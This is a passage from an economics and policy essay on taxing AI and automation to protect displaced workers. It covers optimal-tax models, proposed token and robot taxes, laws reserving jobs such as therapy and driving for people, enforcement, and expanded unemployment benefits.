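Workers leave the affected islands slowly. From American wage records, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7 per cent of workers in automated clerical, sales, factory and transport jobs moved to unaffected work each year. They assume that another 2 per cent retire each year and that their successors start in other jobs. The share still in the affected jobs after 15 years is then

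e^(−0.047 × 15) = 0.49, or about half

The case for a tax also depends on the government being unable to tell who has lost out to machines. If it could, it would do better to pay those people directly and leave the machines untaxed.

In a simplified version with one group of affected workers, the best tax rate is

(W ÷ M) × v × d

W is the total pay of people still in the affected jobs, and M is what firms spend on the machines. The term v measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person, and d is the percentage fall in their wage when firms use 1 per cent more machines. (The full formula adds a smaller term for everyone else's wages.) If W is $200 billion, M is $100 billion, and v and d are both 0.2, the tax should be 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 per cent. If, fifteen years later, half of the workers have left, firms spend twice as much on machines and nothing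 else has changed, the tax should be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, because it now helps fewer people and discourages more spending.

Lehr and Restrepo's estimated tax on the automation of routine work from 1986 starts at 7 to 16 per cent, depending on whether workers can borrow and share risks. In the most cautious case, it starts at 7 per cent and falls to 2.5 per cent by 2010. Without a tax, the affected workers end up 1 to 3 per cent worse off over their lives, while everyone else gains about 8 per cent. The tax improves the affected workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points.

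A tax on the machines is most useful in the early years, when firms are still spending little on them, because it does little damage and gives workers time to save. If workers can save, the best policy keeps the machines out almost entirely for four or five years. But the tax also raises pay in jobs that will disappear, which gives people less reason to leave them. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the tax should fall faster, and in some cases the government should subsidise the machines by 2020.

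They do not recommend slowing invention. A tax raises money that the government can hand out, whereas slower progress raises none and leaves everyone with worse machines. A ban on using a machine raises no money either. They calculate that halving the pace of progress would have lowered welfare by 0.42 per cent, even with no tax in place.

### How large a tax?

Other economists recommend taxes of similar size for different reasons. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models a government that can see what people earn but not which occupation they trained for. If it helps low earners generously, skilled workers can cut their hours and claim the help too. A robot tax avoids some of this problem by raising routine workers' pay directly. The tax should end once the workers who chose their trades before robots arrived have retired, because younger people can train for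 something else. Later governments would be tempted to keep it, so the plan works only if the government that introduces the tax can bind its successors.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for taxing automation even if the government does not care about inequality. Displaced workers expect their pay to recover but often cannot borrow against it, so a dollar now is worth far more to them than a dollar in ten years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The tax they recommend would lengthen the time needed to complete half of the automation from 16 years to 22.

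In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning aim to reduce lasting inequality with a tax based on evidence of how robots changed wages at different levels of pay. Their tax is the smallest, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). It may shrink further as robots spread, because each additional robot changes wages less.

| Model | Tax on the machines | Later path |
|---|---|---|
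| Lehr and Restrepo | 7–16% at first | 2.5% after 24 years in the most cautious case |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | 7% in the first decade | 3% in the second, 1% in the third, then zero |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5% at first | 7% after a decade, about zero by year 25 |
| Costinot and Werning | 1–3.7% | No fixed end, but may fall as robots spread |

These taxes might do little to slow AI. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a small tax can delay automation for years because the machines start out costing as much as the workers and are only about a quarter cheaper after two decades. But if AI can do a $50,000 job for $15,000, a 10 per cent tax adds $1,500 and the employer still saves $33,500. The tax would have to reach 233 per cent to remove the saving.

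Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, make a case for a tax of more than 100 per cent. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the whole saving, but laid-off workers spend less, and that loss falls on every firm in the industry. In their example, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and people who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their lost income. Replacing a worker who earns $100 therefore saves the firm $70 and costs the industry

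0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × $100 = $35 in sales

Where many firms compete, each one ignores almost all of the $35 and automates twice as much as would be best for them collectively. A tax of about $35 per automated task, more than the $30 the AI costs, would correct this. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much of their gains the owners spend and how quickly workers find new jobs. Governments and central banks can also support spending without taxing AI.

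In some models, the best policy is to have no robot tax. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the damage to long-run investment outweighs the gain from sharing income more evenly. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, points out that delaying a technology also delays the discovery of its harms if regulators can discover them only by seeing people use it. That objection is stronger for unknown dangers than for job losses, which economists already know to look for.

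AI also threatens office workers who earn more than the clerks and machinists of the 1980s. Many have savings, which lowers v in the formula and therefore the best tax. But *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax becomes worthwhile once these workers start to consider manual jobs, and that this could happen soon.

Retraining could reduce the need to slow AI adoption. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models workers queuing for a limited number of training places, some of whom leave the workforce for good. In the model, the best speed of adoption is lower than the one firms choose, but it rises as retraining capacity grows.

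### Taxes that governments have tried or proposed

Few governments have taxed automation, and those that have did so lightly. South Korea reduced a tax credit for investment in it. European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but dropped it, and Geneva's parliament proposed taxing automated supermarket tills. Nevada has a 3 per cent excise tax on rides in autonomous vehicles, but it taxes taxi and ride-hailing fares at the same rate, so human drivers gain no advantage.

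Proposals in the United States range from a tax on the energy that data centres use to taxes on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a token tax bill in August 2026. The money would pay for work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A bill from Senator Mark Kelly would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a trust fund for workers (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

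Supporters disagree about who should pay. Casar argued in The American Prospect for charging AI providers more when they sell to big corporations, partly to save jobs. In a Brookings piece, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose taxing tokens sold to final users and exempting sales between businesses, so that firms keep adopting AI. Their version would raise money but would not discourage employers from replacing workers with AI.

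Casar also argues that current taxes reward automation. An American employer pays 7.65 per cent payroll tax on most wages, or $3,825 on a $50,000 salary, and none on software. The Tax Foundation replies that firms can deduct all of a worker's pay from their taxable profits but cannot always deduct the full cost of equipment. Both are right about the taxes they describe. A charge of about 7.65 per cent on AI services would remove software's payroll tax advantage and is close to the rates in the table.

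Other advocates mainly want to replace lost revenue. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, simulate automation in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In their simulation, output grows by 12 per cent, but government deficits rise by nearly 1 per cent of output if public services keep up with demand. The simulation leaves out any rise in unemployment, so actual deficits could be larger.

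Legislators would also have to define what they are taxing. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the think tank American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Tokens are easier to count, but their price keeps changing. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens is 5 per cent of the price at $10 per million and 50 per cent at $1, so a fixed charge would be proportionally highest for the cheapest models.

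### Jobs that the law keeps for people

In August 2025, Illinois passed the best-known law limiting AI in a particular occupation. It bars AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions, though licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The state's professional regulator can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar ban two months earlier, with fines of up to $15,000. Both states passed these laws to protect patients, and any protection for therapists' jobs is a side effect.

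Some therapy apps blocked users in Illinois after the ban, while others kept running. Any fines under the two laws have attracted little notice. The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so an app can stay legal by changing its description. People can also discuss their problems with a general chatbot that is not marketed as a therapist.

In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills requiring a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. State regulations already kept such trucks off public roads, though the motor vehicle department proposed in 2025 to let companies test them. When New York City let the robotaxi company Waymo begin tests in 2025, the permit required a trained specialist behind the wheel.

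New York State's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act bars state agencies from using AI in ways that displace current employees, cut their hours or pay, or take over their existing duties. The state must also keep an inventory of its AI systems. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2024, and the legislature amended it in early 2025. It appears to set no fine, so employees would probably have to rely on their unions to bring complaints.

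Public-sector workers are in a better position than most. Their unions have lawyers and can read the inventory, and agencies have no shareholders pressing them to cut staff. But a legislature that needs to save money can change the law.

### Ways round a limit

AI often leaves no mark on the finished work. A translator who corrects a chatbot's draft delivers a text that looks like any other, and the only record may be on the AI supplier's servers. By contrast, an inspector in India could examine cloth for signs that it was woven on a power loom.

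Employers can also present replacement as assistance. Suppose that a therapist sees 25 clients a week for 50 minutes each, or 1,250 minutes in all. A clinic could have AI interview the clients and draft treatment plans, then give the therapist five minutes to approve each one. One therapist could then handle

1,250 ÷ 5 = 250 clients a week

and replace nine colleagues. Illinois forbids the AI interviews, but a looser law that required only a human decision would allow all of this. In the same way, a trucking company that must keep a person on board could hire an attendant at lower pay than a driver.

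Firms can also send work abroad. If an American company buys finished bookkeeping from a foreign contractor that uses AI for everything, the company's own bookkeepers lose their jobs and the United States has no AI purchase to tax. A tax on imported services could close part of the gap, but customs officers cannot tell how a spreadsheet was made, just as they could not tell how ribbon was made.

The LOADinG Act gives less protection to people the state has not yet hired. An agency that leaves a retired clerk's post empty has displaced nobody, although a union could argue that software has taken over the clerk's duties. A tax on AI use protects future hires better, because the employer pays it whether the software replaces a current employee or does the work of someone who would have been hired.

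### Where officials could check

A few large companies supply much of the AI that businesses use, and they already count tokens to bill their customers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments could collect a token tax at the point of sale, using tools they are developing to monitor AI computing. Auditing a dozen suppliers is much easier than inspecting India's power-loom workshops. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax would need evidence of how much each firm automates, and purchase records could supply some of it.

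Suppliers' records of how much AI each customer bought are enough for a tax. They would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on replacing workers, because they do not show whether the AI replaced a worker or helped one. Some firms would also stay out of these records by downloading a model and running it on their own computers. The cost and trouble of doing so would deter small firms more than large ones, which have the most jobs to automate.

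Regulators can threaten to take away a professional's licence. Suppose a therapist lets a chatbot run five extra sessions a week at $100 each for 48 weeks, earning $24,000. A single $10,000 fine would not deter this even if it were certain. If the therapist also lost the right to practise for a year, and with it $80,000 in income, the total penalty would be $90,000. Breaking the law would then be profitable on average only if the chance of punishment were below 27 per cent (24,000 ÷ 90,000). Clients know when they are talking to a machine, but those happy with a cheaper session have little reason to report it. An app company without a licence has none to lose, so it risks only the fine.

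Vehicles are the easiest to check, because anyone can see an empty driver's seat and the number plate identifies the owner. Officials can also refuse or withdraw a permit, which costs a robotaxi company far more than a fine. Like New Jersey's petrol attendants, drivers work in public and in a fixed place. But removing drivers saves much more money than removing attendants, so companies have far more reason to lobby for a change in the law.

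### Paying people who lose their jobs

Governments can also allow automation and support the people who lose their jobs to it. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, up from the usual maximum of 26. The bill would also set national minimum standards and create an allowance for jobseekers outside the present system, such as gig workers. People displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. A separate Wyden proposal would tax data centres, partly to fund help for workers.

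AI could destroy many jobs without triggering the longer benefits. If the 8.5 per cent trigger applies to the national unemployment rate, which was 4.1 per cent in October, about 7.3 million more people would have to be out of work at once. That is roughly 50 times the number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI between January and November, and far more than a collapse in translators' or programmers' jobs alone would produce. National unemployment has reached 8.5 per cent in only two periods since the mid-1980s, after the financial crisis and during the pandemic.

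Another weakness of the retraining support is that someone must decide whether technology caused the job loss. Officials had to make a similar judgement for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Lehr and Restrepo describe its certification process as costly and subjective. They cite estimates that total government transfers rose by about 10 cents for every dollar workers lost to import competition, with less than one cent coming from this programme. If officials relied on employers' statements about AI, few workers in New York would qualify, since employers there have left the box on the form blank. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids the problem because eligibility doesn't depend on whether a machine was involved, though in recent years only about three in ten unemployed Americans have drawn it.

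The workers the trade programme did reach seem to have gained. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases were assigned, largely by chance, to lenient or strict investigators. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when its authorisation lapsed.

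Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 to match the benefit of their automation tax. That comes to $20 billion for a million workers, far more than the trade programme's budget. An extra 26 weeks of unemployment benefit at $450 a week, close to the recent average, would provide $11,700.

Wyden's bill had little chance in a Republican Senate. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the bill.
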